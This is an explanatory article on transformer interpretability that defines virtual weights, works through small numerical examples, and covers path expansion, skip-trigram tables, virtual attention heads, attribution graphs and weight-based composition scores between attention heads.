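# Virtual weights: reading direct connections between distant transformer components from the weights

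## What is a virtual weight?

A virtual weight is a number that gives the strength of the direct connection between two parts of a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. The two parts may be in neighbouring layers or dozens of layers apart. Training sets this number only indirectly. An analyst computes it afterwards by multiplying the earlier part's output weights by the later part's input weights. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described the idea under this name. The paper belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the internals of trained networks to work out what they compute.

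In older and simpler networks, where each layer feeds only the next, the weight between two neurons in consecutive layers is a stored parameter, so no virtual weight is needed. Neurons further apart affect each other only through the layers between them, as Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) point out in *Circuit Tracing*. A transformer stores no weights between its neurons, even in adjacent layers, because every layer adds its output to a common pool and takes its input from that pool. The virtual weight between two neurons is calculated by multiplying the weights that write the first neuron's output into the pool by the weights that read the second neuron's input from it.

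The product is the same whatever text the model is processing, which is its main appeal. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* starts from the hope of reading a network like a computer program, with a description that holds in every context, and the weights are the obvious place to look for such a description.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An embedding matrix turns each input token into a vector, a list of numbers whose length ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. The model's layers then add to these vectors. An unembedding matrix turns the final vector at each position into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities for the next token.

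Most layers contain two kinds of component. One kind, the attention head, moves information between positions. A head computes a query, a key and a value from the vector at each position. These three vectors are much shorter than the original, often 64 or 128 numbers long. The dot product of the current position's query with an earlier position's key scores how much the head should draw on that earlier position, and softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to one. The head averages the values according to those shares, and an output matrix converts the result back to a full-length vector.

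MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on each position separately. Each neuron in an MLP layer takes a weighted sum of the incoming vector's coordinates and passes it through a nonlinear activation function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. The neuron then outputs its own fixed vector, multiplied by that activation. The fixed vector for neuron j is column j of the layer's output matrix, as *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) explains.

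Transformer components share the residual stream. At each position, it holds a running sum, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes as the input embeddings plus the outputs of every component so far. A component here is any unit that takes input from the stream and adds output to it, such as an attention head, an MLP layer or a single neuron. Researchers say that a component "reads" when it multiplies the stream by a matrix and "writes" when it adds a vector to it. Both operations are linear, and the stream itself does no processing.

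A linear residual stream is less common than it may sound. Elhage and colleagues note that even ResNets, the image-recognition networks closest to transformers in this respect, apply nonlinear functions to their residual stream or whenever they access it. In transformers, a normalisation step rescales the stream before each read, so the linear description holds only up to a scale factor that varies with the input.

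### Neurons, features and superposition

Reading a connection is only worthwhile if the things it connects are meaningful. Interpretability researchers use the word "feature" for a recognisable property of the input that a network represents, such as a left-facing curve in a picture or the plural in a sentence. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found the term hard to define satisfactorily and offered three working definitions. They also assumed that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and this assumption is what matters for weights. Under it, a network represents several features at once by adding up their directions, each scaled by how strongly the feature is present.

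Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated properties, which makes single neurons less convenient as units of analysis. The forum post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* mentions neurons in vision models that fire for both poetry and dice.

Superposition is the leading explanation for polysemantic neurons. A network in superposition represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are nearly at right angles. One active feature then looks like a faint activation of many others, which is tolerable as long as most features are absent most of the time and activation functions filter out the small errors. If a layer holds more features than neurons, some of its neurons have to serve several features, which makes them polysemantic. Superposition also applies to spaces without neurons, such as the residual stream.

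Because some neurons are polysemantic, researchers train auxiliary networks whose units each represent one feature. Like a neuron, each learned feature has one vector for reading from the residual stream and another for writing to it, so the same definition of a virtual weight applies.

### The definition

Suppose an earlier component has n units with activations a, a column of n numbers. It writes W_out a into a stream of width d, so W_out has d rows and one column for each source unit. A later component has m units and reads with a matrix W_in, which has one row for each reading unit and d columns. By the time the later component reads, the stream x holds the embedding x₀, the term W_out a and whatever else other components have added. Multiplying by W_in gives

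```
W_in x  =  W_in x₀  +  ...  +  (W_in W_out) a  +  ...
```

The matrix in brackets is the virtual weight matrix, V = W_in W_out, which has m rows and n columns. The entry V_ij is the dot product of reader i's reading vector with source j's writing vector. If source j's activation goes up by one and nothing else in the stream changes, the input to reader i changes by V_ij. A positive entry excites the reader, a negative entry inhibits it, and zero means there is no direct connection. Because a dot product equals the two lengths times the cosine of the angle between the vectors, an entry can be large because the vectors point the same way or just because they are long.

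The formula does not depend on the distance between the layers. A vector that layer 3 adds to the stream is still a term of the sum when layer 40 reads it, so computing V for that pair takes the same multiplication as for two adjacent layers. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) also conclude from the additivity of the stream that any component's output can influence any later component. This allows for many possible connections, even among neurons alone. Li and Subramani's five open models of modest size have between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons each, and even the smallest count gives more than 20 billion pairs of an earlier and a later neuron.

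A term stays in the sum, but a later component can cancel it by adding its negative. Elhage and colleagues found hints that some components do this. They found MLP neurons whose reading and writing vectors point in nearly opposite directions, so the neuron writes roughly the negative of what it reads. They also found attention heads that attend mostly to the current token and whose output reverses part of their input. They suspected that these components manage memory by freeing up room in the stream, though they said the deletion might happen only under certain conditions.

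Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) give the same product in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* and specify that a virtual weight covers only the path from one component's write to another component's read. The nonlinear steps (the activation function of an MLP and the softmax of an attention head) happen inside the components at either end.

Attention heads need one refinement, because they read the stream through three matrices. W_Q produces the query, W_K the key and W_V the value, so an earlier component with writing matrix W_out has three sets of virtual weights to the same head:

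- W_Q W_out gives its effect on what the head looks for from the current position.
- W_K W_out gives its effect on how readily the head, working at this position or a later one, draws on the position where the component wrote.
- W_V W_out gives its effect on the information that the head carries away from that position.

An individual entry of these three matrices means little, however, because the coordinates of a query or a value are not units in the way neurons are. For example, rotating a head's queries and keys together would leave every attention score unchanged. Measures of head connections therefore need to use the whole matrix.

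The same scheme covers the embedding matrix W_E, which writes tokens into the residual stream, and the unembedding matrix W_U, which reads from it to produce logits. Their product W_U W_E connects every input token directly to every possible next token. Elhage and colleagues say this product helps capture common word pairs, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama".

### An example in three dimensions

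Take a stream with only three dimensions. Two source neurons, A and B, write into it, and two later neurons, P and Q, read from it.

```
         A  B
W_out = [1  0]      W_in = [1  0 -1]  P      V = W_in W_out = [0 -1]  P
        [0  1]             [0  2  0]  Q                       [0  2]  Q
        [1  1]                                                 A  B
```

Source A writes the vector (1, 0, 1), the first column of W_out. Reader P takes the first coordinate minus the third, which gives 1 − 1 = 0. Reader Q takes twice the second coordinate, which is also 0. So the column for A in V is zero. When A's activation is one, it adds a vector of length √2 to the stream, but that vector contributes nothing to either reader's input.

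Source B writes (0, 1, 1), a vector of the same length. The sum is 0 − 1 = −1 for P and 2 × 1 = 2 for Q, so B inhibits P and excites Q.

Working out how A and B affect P requires the full product. Their vectors in the stream are the same size, so size doesn't distinguish them. Both sources write a 1 to the third coordinate, which P reads with weight −1, so that coordinate alone would suggest that both inhibit P. A does not, because its contribution through the first coordinate cancels the one through the third.

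### Rotation and rank

The coordinates in the example are arbitrary. Suppose a rotation R turns every vector in the stream. To keep the model's behaviour the same, the writing matrix becomes R W_out and the reading matrix becomes W_in Rᵀ, where the transpose Rᵀ undoes the rotation. The new virtual weights are W_in Rᵀ R W_out, which equals V because Rᵀ R is the identity.

For example, suppose we rotate every vector by a quarter turn in the plane of the first two coordinates, which sends (x, y, z) to (−y, x, z). A now writes (0, 1, 1) and B writes (−1, 0, 1), while P reads with (0, 1, −1) and Q reads with (−2, 0, 0). Every vector has changed, and A now writes the vector that B used to write. But P's dot products with A and B are still 0 and −1, and Q's are still 0 and 2.

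*Toy Models of Superposition* generalizes the argument using word embeddings. Multiplying the embeddings by any invertible matrix M, and the weights that follow by M⁻¹, gives an identical model with entirely different coordinates. The stream has no privileged basis, meaning that nothing in the architecture singles out its individual coordinates, so it makes no sense to ask what coordinate 17 stands for. The architecture does, however, single out rows and columns of V that belong to neurons, because the activation function acts on each neuron separately.

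The rank of a matrix is the number of its rows that are linearly independent, and a product of matrices cannot have a higher rank than the narrowest dimension it passes through. The rank of V is therefore at most d, the width of the stream, however many units lie at either end. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. With a three-dimensional stream, two such layers would have twelve neurons each and 144 virtual weights between them, but V would have a rank of at most three, so nine of its rows would be weighted sums of the other three.

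An n-by-n matrix of rank d has 2nd − d² free numbers. For n = 12 and d = 3, that is 63, and the other 81 weights follow from those. (The d² is subtracted because changing M alters the two factors but not their product.) The small model in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* connects 4,096 tokens to 4,096 logits through a stream of width 256. It has about 16.8 million virtual weights but at most about 2 million degrees of freedom, so training could not have set most of those weights independently.

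### Why study the weights and not the stream?

All communication between components passes through the residual stream, and some methods examine it directly. The logit lens, which the LessWrong user Nostalgebraist proposed, multiplies the stream at an intermediate layer by the unembedding matrix to show how the prediction develops from layer to layer. Elhage and colleagues started from the same linear structure but decided that the stream "isn't actually the fundamental object to study". Because the stream is a sum of many components' outputs, they preferred to multiply out the weights and follow each output separately.

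Elhage and colleagues turned to virtual weights mainly because the residual stream is crowded. Halfway through a transformer with 50 layers, 25 MLP layers have already written to the stream and 25 have yet to read from it. Each layer has four neurons per stream dimension, so there are 100 times as many neurons before the midpoint as the stream has dimensions, and the same number after it. They call an activation with far fewer dimensions than the layers on either side a bottleneck activation, and expected it to be unusually hard to interpret. The vector at the midpoint is a sum, and many different sets of messages could produce it. Virtual weights separate these messages by which component writes them and which reads them.

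Two facts may ease the crowding. Elhage and colleagues found that the token embeddings and the unembedding mostly occupy a fairly small fraction of the dimensions, which leaves the rest free for communication between layers. Each head also works with only 64 or 128 dimensions at a time, so two heads can easily write to separate parts of the stream and never interact.

The stream's shortage of dimensions still limits V. The virtual weights from all neurons before the midpoint to all neurons after it form a matrix with 100d rows and 100d columns. It has 10,000d² entries, but the rank limit leaves fewer than 200d² of them free, about 2 percent. Similarly, according to Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, superposition among features forces the weights between those features into superposition too, producing some connections that do nothing useful for the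 model.

### Weight, contribution and total effect

"B has a virtual weight of 2 to Q", "B raises Q by 2" and "B matters for Q" are three separate claims, though it is easy to mistake one for the next.

The virtual weight is a property of the model and is the same for every input. On a given input, the source contributes its activation times the virtual weight. If B has activation 3 on some sentence, it contributes −3 to P and 6 to Q. If B is inactive, it contributes nothing. Even a very large virtual weight has no practical importance if the source is never active when the target could respond. Ameisen and colleagues use this relation for pairs of learned features. They call the path "residual-direct", meaning that the source writes to the stream and the target reads from it at the same position.

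Two other kinds of path can connect a source to a target. On an attention-direct path, one or more attention heads carry the source's output to another position before the target reads it. One can still multiply out the weights, with the heads' matrices in the middle of the product, but the contribution then depends on the attention pattern for that input as well as on the source's activation. An indirect path runs through other features.

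The total causal effect includes all of these. It is the change in the reader when someone intervenes on the source in the running model, for example by setting its activation to zero, and lets every later component respond. Two additions to the three-dimensional example show how much this effect can differ from the virtual weight.

First, suppose a ReLU neuron between the sources and the readers reads the first coordinate and writes (0, 1, 0). A's virtual weight to Q is still zero. But when A's activation is 3, the new neuron reads 3 and writes (0, 3, 0). Q doubles the second coordinate and receives 6, so removing A would lower Q's input by 6. If the new neuron had a threshold of 4, an activation of 3 in A would have no effect on Q, while an activation of 6 would raise Q's input by 4, so no single number can describe A's total effect on Q for all inputs.

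If that neuron is replaced with one that reads the second coordinate and writes (0, −1, −1), the negative of B's vector, the new neuron deletes B's output. When B's activation is 3, B still contributes −3 and 6 directly to P and Q, but the deleting neuron contributes 3 and −6. B's total effect on both readers is therefore zero for any positive activation. Its virtual weights are still −1 and 2, because the cancellation happens along a second path and leaves the direct path unchanged. A component can therefore have no total effect on a reader despite a large virtual weight, or affect it despite a virtual weight of zero.

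*Circuit Insights* (2025) compared connections read from a model's weights with a graph of its computation on one prompt, "The team completed all". Two strong connections from features in earlier layers to the same feature appeared in both. The graph also contained edges that could not be read from the weights alone because they depended on the preceding words.

Ameisen and colleagues tested whether direct connections can be combined to predict total effects. They used ablation, which means removing a feature and measuring what changes. They scored each feature's influence on the output by adding up all the paths through the graph for a prompt, including those with several steps. This score predicted the effect of removing the feature significantly better than its direct edges did. For pairs of features, the all-paths score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how much removing the earlier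 feature changed the later one.

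## How does path expansion turn a transformer into a sum of paths?

A virtual weight describes a single step between two components, and path expansion chains these steps together. It multiplies out all the layers of a transformer into a sum, where each term corresponds to one path from an input token to the logits. Elhage and colleagues developed the method on small attention-only transformers, which have no MLP layers, and ignored biases and normalisation to simplify the algebra.

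The algebra needs a compact way to write what an attention head does. A head mixes positions, and it transforms the vectors that it moves between them. Let A be the head's attention pattern, a table in which A_ij is the share of attention that position i gives to position j. Let W_OV = W_O W_V be its OV matrix, the value matrix followed by the output matrix. At position i the head then writes

```
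h(x)_i  =  Σ_j A_ij W_OV x_j
```

Elhage and colleagues shorten this to A ⊗ W_OV. The left factor acts across positions, and the right factor acts on the vector at each position. A step that moves nothing between positions, such as the embedding, has the identity Id on the left. When two steps are applied in a row, their patterns are multiplied together and their weights are multiplied together separately: (A₂ ⊗ W₂)(A₁ ⊗ W₁) = (A₂A₁) ⊗ (W₂W₁).

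### From zero layers to two

A transformer with no layers embeds a token and then unembeds it, so the model T is the product W_U W_E. It can predict the next token only from the current one, so at best it approximates the logarithms of the bigram probabilities, which describe how often each token follows each other token. Every deeper model contains the same term, but there it only has to represent the part of those statistics that the other terms don't.

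One attention layer adds a factor in the middle. The Id in that factor is the residual stream carrying the embedding past the heads.

```
T  =  (Id ⊗ W_U) · (Id + Σ_h A^h ⊗ W_OV^h) · (Id ⊗ W_E)

   =  Id ⊗ W_U W_E  +  Σ_h A^h ⊗ (W_U W_OV^h W_E)
```

The first line is a product with one factor per layer, and expanding it gives the second line, a sum with one term per path. With 12 heads, the sum has 13 terms: one for the direct path, which is the bigram term again, and one for the path through each head.

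This derivation treats the attention patterns as given, although the model computes them from the input. Each head computes its attention scores using its QK matrix, W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K. Elhage and colleagues justify treating the patterns as given with a thought experiment. They imagine running the model once, recording every attention pattern, and then running it again on the same text with those patterns fixed. In the second run the logits are a linear function of the tokens, and the expansion is exact. The expansion shows what each head moved, but it doesn't explain why the head attended where it did.

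With two layers there are two such factors to multiply out:

```
T  =  Id ⊗ W_U W_E                                             direct path
   +  Σ_h A^h ⊗ (W_U W_OV^h W_E)                               one head, in either layer
   +  Σ_h1,h2 (A^h2 A^h1) ⊗ (W_U W_OV^h2 W_OV^h1 W_E)          a head in layer 1, then one in layer 2
```

The same expansion applies to attention scores. A head in the second layer computes its query and key from a stream that contains the outputs of the first layer. If the first layer has 12 heads, the stream has 13 terms on the query side and 13 on the key side, so each score is a sum of 169 products. Only one of these products compares the two tokens directly. Each of the others includes the output of at least one first-layer head, which therefore affects where the second-layer head attends. Induction heads, which continue sequences that occurred earlier in the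 text, rely on terms of this kind.

### Skip-trigram tables

In a one-layer model, every head's term can be described by two tables with a row and a column for each token in the vocabulary. The table W_U W_OV W_E lists how much attending to a given source token raises or lowers the logit of each possible next token. The other table, W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E, lists how strongly each current token attends to each source token. Together they describe what Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams, which consist of a source token somewhere earlier, the current token, and the next token whose probability changes. One example is "Israel", then "K", then "nes", since Israel's parliament is the Knesset. Most heads in these models used much of their capacity for copying. Some could copy a word even when the vocabulary splits it differently the second time. The word " Ralph" with a space before it is one token,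 but without the space it splits into "R" and "alph", so the head attends from "R" back to " Ralph" and predicts "alph".

The tables also reveal errors that would be hard to explain from the model's behavior alone. A head stores a skip-trigram in two halves, one linking the source token to the current token and the other linking the source token to the next token. A head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must therefore also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

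Elhage and colleagues compared understanding a model this way to understanding a large database. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries. An entry can also be zero just because another head already performs the same function.

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" describes a one-layer model as an ensemble of a bigram model and several skip-trigram models. This drew the objection that the two are not mathematically equivalent. In an ensemble, each source token would change the prediction by a fixed amount, regardless of which other tokens are present. But a head's attention shares add up to one, so attending more to one token means attending less to the rest, and each token's effect depends on the others.

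A small task shows the difference. The first token is "red" or "blue", the second is "up" or "down", and the third is always "then". The next token should be "yes" after "red up" and "blue down", and "no" after the other two combinations. Let r, b, u and d be the fixed amounts that "red", "blue", "up" and "down" add to the score for "yes" minus the score for "no", and let c be the amount that "then" adds. The task requires r + u + c and b + d + c to be positive, so their sum must be positive. It also requires r + d + c and b + u + c to be negative, so their sum must be negative. Both sums equal r + b + u + d + 2c, so no set of skip-trigrams can solve the task.

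Two attention heads in a single layer can make the answer to "up" or "down" depend on whether "red" or "blue" is present. When "blue" is present, the first head gives it such a high score that it attends to almost nothing else, and it writes nothing. When "blue" is absent, the head attends to the second token and promotes "yes" for "up" and "no" for "down". The second head gives "red" the high score and promotes the opposite answers. Nobody could work out the purpose of the first head's entry for "blue" from that entry alone, because its only effect is to switch off the head's other entries. A real model might do something similar on a larger scale. For example, a head that suggests related nouns in news articles could be turned off in computer code by attending to programming keywords and writing nothing.

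One of the paper's authors welcomed the counterexample and described the effect as competition between skip-trigrams. He compared it to how a protein's affinity for another stays the same even if a third protein with a higher affinity binds there first. He said that "independent" in the paper referred to the heads, not to the skip-trigrams within one head, but that he had not realised competition could produce this behaviour. A footnote in the paper does mention that the pattern depends on all the preceding tokens.

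The two sides agree on almost all of the mathematics. The tables still determine a one-layer model's output if one applies the softmax to all the scores together, but the objection rules out reading entries one at a time and adding up their effects. The remaining disagreement is about method. The critics doubt that anyone can understand a model without reference to the text it processes, whereas the author worried more about explanations that fit familiar text but fail on other text.

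### Virtual attention heads

Each two-head term in the expansion has the same form as a one-head term, with a pattern on the left and a matrix on the right. Elhage and colleagues therefore call it a virtual attention head, with pattern A^h2 A^h1 and OV matrix W_OV^h2 W_OV^h1.

Suppose the later head, at position 9, gives 0.9 of its attention to position 6, and the earlier head, at position 6, gives 0.5 of its attention to position 2. Then position 9 receives information from position 2 through position 6 with weight 0.45, and the matrix product sums these weights over all intermediate positions. The result is also a proper attention pattern, because the product of two matrices whose rows each sum to one has rows that sum to one.

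If both heads attend to the previous token, the virtual head they form attends two tokens back. Elhage and colleagues often saw previous-token heads but no ordinary heads that attended two tokens back, perhaps because virtual heads already did this. A virtual head could also combine more abstract patterns, for example to find the subject of the previous clause. They thought virtual heads might suit tasks that involve little information, because an ordinary head has one attention pattern and 64 or more dimensions for carrying information, more than it needs to convey whether a text is in the past tense.

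### Counting paths and pairs

At each layer, a path either goes through one of the H heads or stays in the residual stream, so L layers give (1 + H)^L paths. Two layers of 12 heads each give 1 + 24 + 144 = 169 paths, and twelve such layers give 13¹², or about 2.3 × 10¹³.

Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) derived the same decomposition in *Attention is Not All You Need* some months before Elhage and colleagues, who credit them for it. Dong and colleagues define a path's length as the number of heads on it. A model with L layers and H heads per layer has C(L, l) · H^l paths of length l, where C(L, l) is the number of ways to choose l of the L layers. The twelve-layer model has one path of length zero, 144 of length one and 9,504 of length two. More than three quarters of its paths go through eleven or twelve heads.

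There are far fewer pairs of components than paths. The model's 144 heads form 9,504 pairs in which one head is in an earlier layer than the other. Doubling the number of layers roughly quadruples this figure, to 39,744, but squares the number of paths, to about 5 × 10²⁶. This is one reason to use a graph like Li and Subramani's. Its nodes are components, and an edge joins two of them if the output of one can contribute to the other. The graph only has to store the pairs, since every longer path is a route along its edges.

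A still shorter sum has one term each for the embedding, every head and every MLP layer. Each term is the component's output multiplied by the unembedding matrix. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) uses this kind of sum to score attention heads by their direct effect on the output. The sum still holds in models with MLP layers, apart from the final normalisation, but each contribution is attributed only to the last component that wrote it.

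### Why MLP layers do not simply add more paths

The expansion relies on the fact that when a head's attention pattern is fixed, its output for a sum of inputs equals the sum of its outputs for each input. This is not true of an MLP neuron. Suppose one head adds 3 to the input of a ReLU neuron whose input is otherwise 0, and another head subtracts 2. The neuron outputs 1, but the two inputs would separately produce 3 and 0, which add up to 3. The network has no rule for dividing the output of 1 between the two heads.

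For a block with an attention layer f₁ followed by an MLP layer f₂, the most one can write in general is

```
output  =  x  +  f₁(x)  +  f₂(x + f₁(x))
```

The last term is nested, and splitting it into a path that skips the attention layer and a path that uses it would require f₂ to be linear. *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) explains that the output of a residual network with L linear blocks is an exact sum of 2^L paths, whereas unrolling a network with nonlinear blocks gives only one extra term per block. The paper still obtains 2^L terms in the nonlinear case by replacing each nested function with a weighted sum of Taylor-like approximations, one around each part of its input. The equation then needs a remainder, which in general does not vanish even as the approximations become more detailed.

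Another option is to approximate the block by a linear map around one particular input. *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?* (2026) shows that a small change to the input then splits into a part that bypasses both layers, a part that goes through attention only, a part that goes through the MLP only and a part that goes through both. The split may fail for larger changes.

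Elhage and colleagues took a different course and let the paths end at the neurons. The inputs to the neurons of a one-layer model expand just as the logits do:

```
neuron inputs  =  W_in W_E  +  Σ_h A^h ⊗ (W_in W_OV^h W_E)
```

The first term gives the direct effect of each token on each neuron, and the others give the effect of tokens that a head has attended to. A new set of paths starts from the neuron's activation and leads to the logits or to later neurons. Between two MLP layers, the direct term is the virtual weight matrix W_in W_out, and each head in between adds a term A^h ⊗ (W_in W_OV^h W_out). Elhage and colleagues liken this set of matrices, one for each head, to the weights between two neurons in a convolutional image network, where there is one weight for each relative position.

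### Adding up all the paths without listing them

Although the twelve-layer model has trillions of paths, computing their sum takes little work. All paths meet in the residual stream between layers, so one can add up their contributions there before moving to the next layer. The computation starts with the row of W_U for one possible next token and multiplies it by the last layer's factor, (Id + Σ_h A^h ⊗ W_OV^h). It then multiplies the result by each earlier layer's factor in turn, down to the embedding, so that after twelve such steps the result includes every path.

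Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing derivatives in neural networks, handles the same problem this way. According to *Calculus on Computational Graphs*, it merges paths at every node and so processes each edge exactly once. Saghir (2017), in *The many incarnations of computational graphs, linearization, and dynamic programming*, finds the same saving in several other algorithms, including the Viterbi algorithm, which computes the most probable sequence of hidden states.

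Ameisen and colleagues use backpropagation in this way to build attribution graphs, which represent a model's computation on one prompt. The nodes are mainly the input tokens, the active learned features that stand in for the MLP layers, and the candidate outputs. Many residual-direct and attention-direct paths can connect two nodes, and the edge between them is the sum of these paths. To compute it, Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention patterns and normalisation scales fixed, block the MLP outputs, and run backpropagation from the target feature. One backward pass yields all the edges into that target.

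The finished graph raises the problem again one level up, because of the indirect paths through other features. Let A now stand for the matrix of edges instead of an attention pattern, with A_ji the strength of the edge from node i to node j. The entry (A²)_ji is the sum of A_jk A_ki over all intermediate nodes k, which is the total over all two-step paths from i to j. Likewise, A³ covers the three-step paths. The total influence along paths of every length is

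```
B  =  A + A² + A³ + ...  =  (I − A)⁻¹ − I
```

The formula holds because multiplying (I − A) by (I + A + A² + ...) cancels every term except I. The series is finite because edges only run forward through the model, so no path can visit a node twice.

Before applying the formula, Ameisen and colleagues replace each edge with its absolute value and rescale the edges so that those entering any one node add up to one. If a token e contributes 4 to a feature f and 1 to an output o, while f contributes −3 to o, the rescaled edges are 1 from e to f, 0.25 from e to o and 0.75 from f to o. The influence of e on o is then 0.25 + 1 × 0.75 = 1, four times its direct edge. Because the signs have been removed, the score adds the two paths from e even though they push the output in opposite directions. It measures how much a node takes part in the computation but doesn't show when paths cancel.

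Ameisen and colleagues use these scores to prune their graphs. They keep the nodes that account for about 80 percent of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98 percent of what remains. This typically leaves one node in ten and about one edge in 500.

### Which paths matter?

Researchers described image-recognition networks as collections of paths before they described transformers that way. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) noted that each path through a residual network either enters or skips every block, so n blocks give 2^n paths. They deleted single blocks from a trained network with 54 blocks and 110 layers, and most deletions made no noticeable difference. Deleting any layer from an older type of network without skip connections reduced it to guessing. Veit and colleagues explained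 that deleting a block leaves half of the residual network's paths intact, whereas deleting a layer breaks the older network's only path.

They also measured how much gradient, the signal that adjusts the weights in training, came through paths of different lengths. More than 95 percent of the paths go through 19 to 35 blocks, but nearly all of the gradient came from paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45 percent of all paths. When they retrained the network with only 23 randomly chosen blocks active at a time, to imitate those shorter paths, its error was 5.96 percent, compared with 6.10 percent for normal training. *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) supports the same view. A network of 14 layers with ten parallel branches per block had an error of 6.42 percent, close to the 6.37 percent of a 110-layer network with as many parameters. An eight-layer version did worse, at 7.37 percent,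 so depth still mattered.

"Ensemble" is a loose description of these networks. Their blocks are nonlinear, so the output is not a sum over the paths, and deleting a block changes the input of every later one. The gradient measurements are better justified, because the derivative of each block at a given input is a linear map. Chen and colleagues note that gradients therefore expand into exponentially many paths.

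Dong and colleagues gave a theoretical reason to expect long paths through attention heads to matter less. Each head averages over positions, and repeated averaging makes the vectors at all positions alike. They proved that, if the size of the weights is bounded, a network made only of attention layers loses the differences between positions extremely fast as it gets deeper. Skip connections prevent this by providing short paths. Dong and colleagues then trained six-layer transformers on three small tasks and tested random samples of paths of each length on their own. Paths through one head reached accuracies above 0.8 on memorising sequences, 0.6 on sorting letters and 0.65 on finding the outline of a set of points. Longer paths did little better than guessing. But a path that is useless alone may still usefully correct the others, which this test would not detect.

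Elhage and colleagues instead measured how much each length of path adds to the shorter ones. They could not simply switch off the two-head paths, because the running model never computes these separately. Their algorithm isolates them by running the model several times on the same text:

1. Run the model normally and save all the attention patterns.
2. Run it with those patterns forced into place. Save each head's output, but add zeros to the stream instead. The logits now contain only the direct path.
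3. Run it again with the same patterns, adding the head outputs saved in the previous run and saving the new ones. The logits now contain the direct path and all one-head paths.
4. Repeat. Each run allows paths with one more head.

The method works because every head in step 2 receives only the embedding as input, so the saved outputs cannot include the output of any other head. The drop in loss from one run to the next measures how much the longer paths help. For a two-layer model, the procedure is complete after step 3 is repeated once. A twelve-layer model would need 13 runs with forced patterns.

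In the small two-layer model tested, the two-head paths had only a small effect. Of the one-head paths, those through the second layer deserved the most attention. With 12 heads per layer, the two-head paths make up 144 of the 169 terms, and one can set them aside and still explain most of what the model gains from the value paths. Connections between heads can still matter, because every run used the attention patterns from the full model, which preserved any influence the first layer had on where the second-layer heads attend.

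Elhage and colleagues expected virtual heads to matter more in larger models, where the number of two-head combinations grows with the square of the number of layers. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), which studies how current open models label a new item using labelled examples in the prompt, describes a case that fits this expectation. One group of heads collects the label information at the final position, and heads in the last six layers read it and write the logits. Flipping the classes moved the answer's score by 1.33, and the late heads accounted for 1.12 of that change. A sum of direct contributions would attribute all 1.12 to the late heads, although they received the information from earlier ones.

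## How is a connection between two attention heads measured from their weights?

An earlier attention head can affect a later one through the later head's query, key or value matrix. Elhage and colleagues call these three routes query, key and value composition. Query and key composition change where the later head attends. Value composition changes what information it moves, and the two heads then form a virtual attention head.

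Each kind of composition has its own score. Here h1 is the earlier head and h2 the later one:

```
query:   ‖(W_QK^h2)ᵀ W_OV^h1‖  /  (‖W_QK^h2‖ · ‖W_OV^h1‖)
key:     ‖W_QK^h2 W_OV^h1‖     /  (‖W_QK^h2‖ · ‖W_OV^h1‖)
value:   ‖W_OV^h2 W_OV^h1‖     /  (‖W_OV^h2‖ · ‖W_OV^h1‖)
```

The double bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. W_OV^h1 determines what the earlier head writes. The later head scores position j from position i as x_iᵀ W_QK x_j, so W_QK multiplies the key-side vector directly, and its transpose multiplies the query-side vector. Since W_QK is W_Qᵀ W_K and W_OV is W_O W_V, the product in the key score is W_Qᵀ (W_K W_O) W_V, where W_K W_O is the matrix of virtual weights between the two heads. Dividing by the norms removes the effect of the matrices' overall size and gives a number between 0 and 1.

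### What counts as a high score?

The singular value decomposition shows what the score measures. It splits any matrix into components that each take in one direction, multiply by a number called the singular value, and send the result out along another direction. The input directions are at right angles to each other, and so are the output directions. A head that works with 64 dimensions has at most 64 components. Richard Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, gives the squared score in terms of these directions:

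```
C²  =  Σ_k,l  p_k q_l cos²θ_kl
```

Here p_k is the share of the later head's total squared singular values that belongs to its k-th input direction, q_l is the corresponding share for the earlier head's l-th output direction, and θ_kl is the angle between the two directions. The squared score is therefore a weighted average of squared cosines. It is zero if the later head reads nothing that the earlier head writes. It reaches 1 only if each head uses a single direction and the two directions coincide. Two heads that each use the same 64 directions equally have a squared score of 64 × (1/64)², or 1/64, which gives a score of only 0.125.

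The same formula gives the score expected by chance. If one head's directions are randomly rotated relative to the other's, each cos²θ_kl has the same distribution as the square of one coordinate of a random d-dimensional unit vector. The d squared coordinates add up to 1 and have equal expected values, so each has an expected value of 1/d. Because the weights in the formula add up to 1, C² also has an expected value of 1/d. GPT-2 small, the 2019 model on which researchers have tested most of these methods, has a stream of width 768, so unrelated heads score about 1/√768, or 0.036. In a stream of width 4,096, they would score about 0.016.

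A raw score is hard to interpret without this baseline, because even strong connections can score close to 0 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) derives an approximation for how much the overlap between random subspaces varies. For two heads in GPT-2 small that use all their 64 directions equally, it implies a standard deviation of about 0.0004 around the chance score of 0.036, so a score of 0.04 would be about eleven standard deviations above chance. Real heads use some directions much more than others, which makes their scores vary more.

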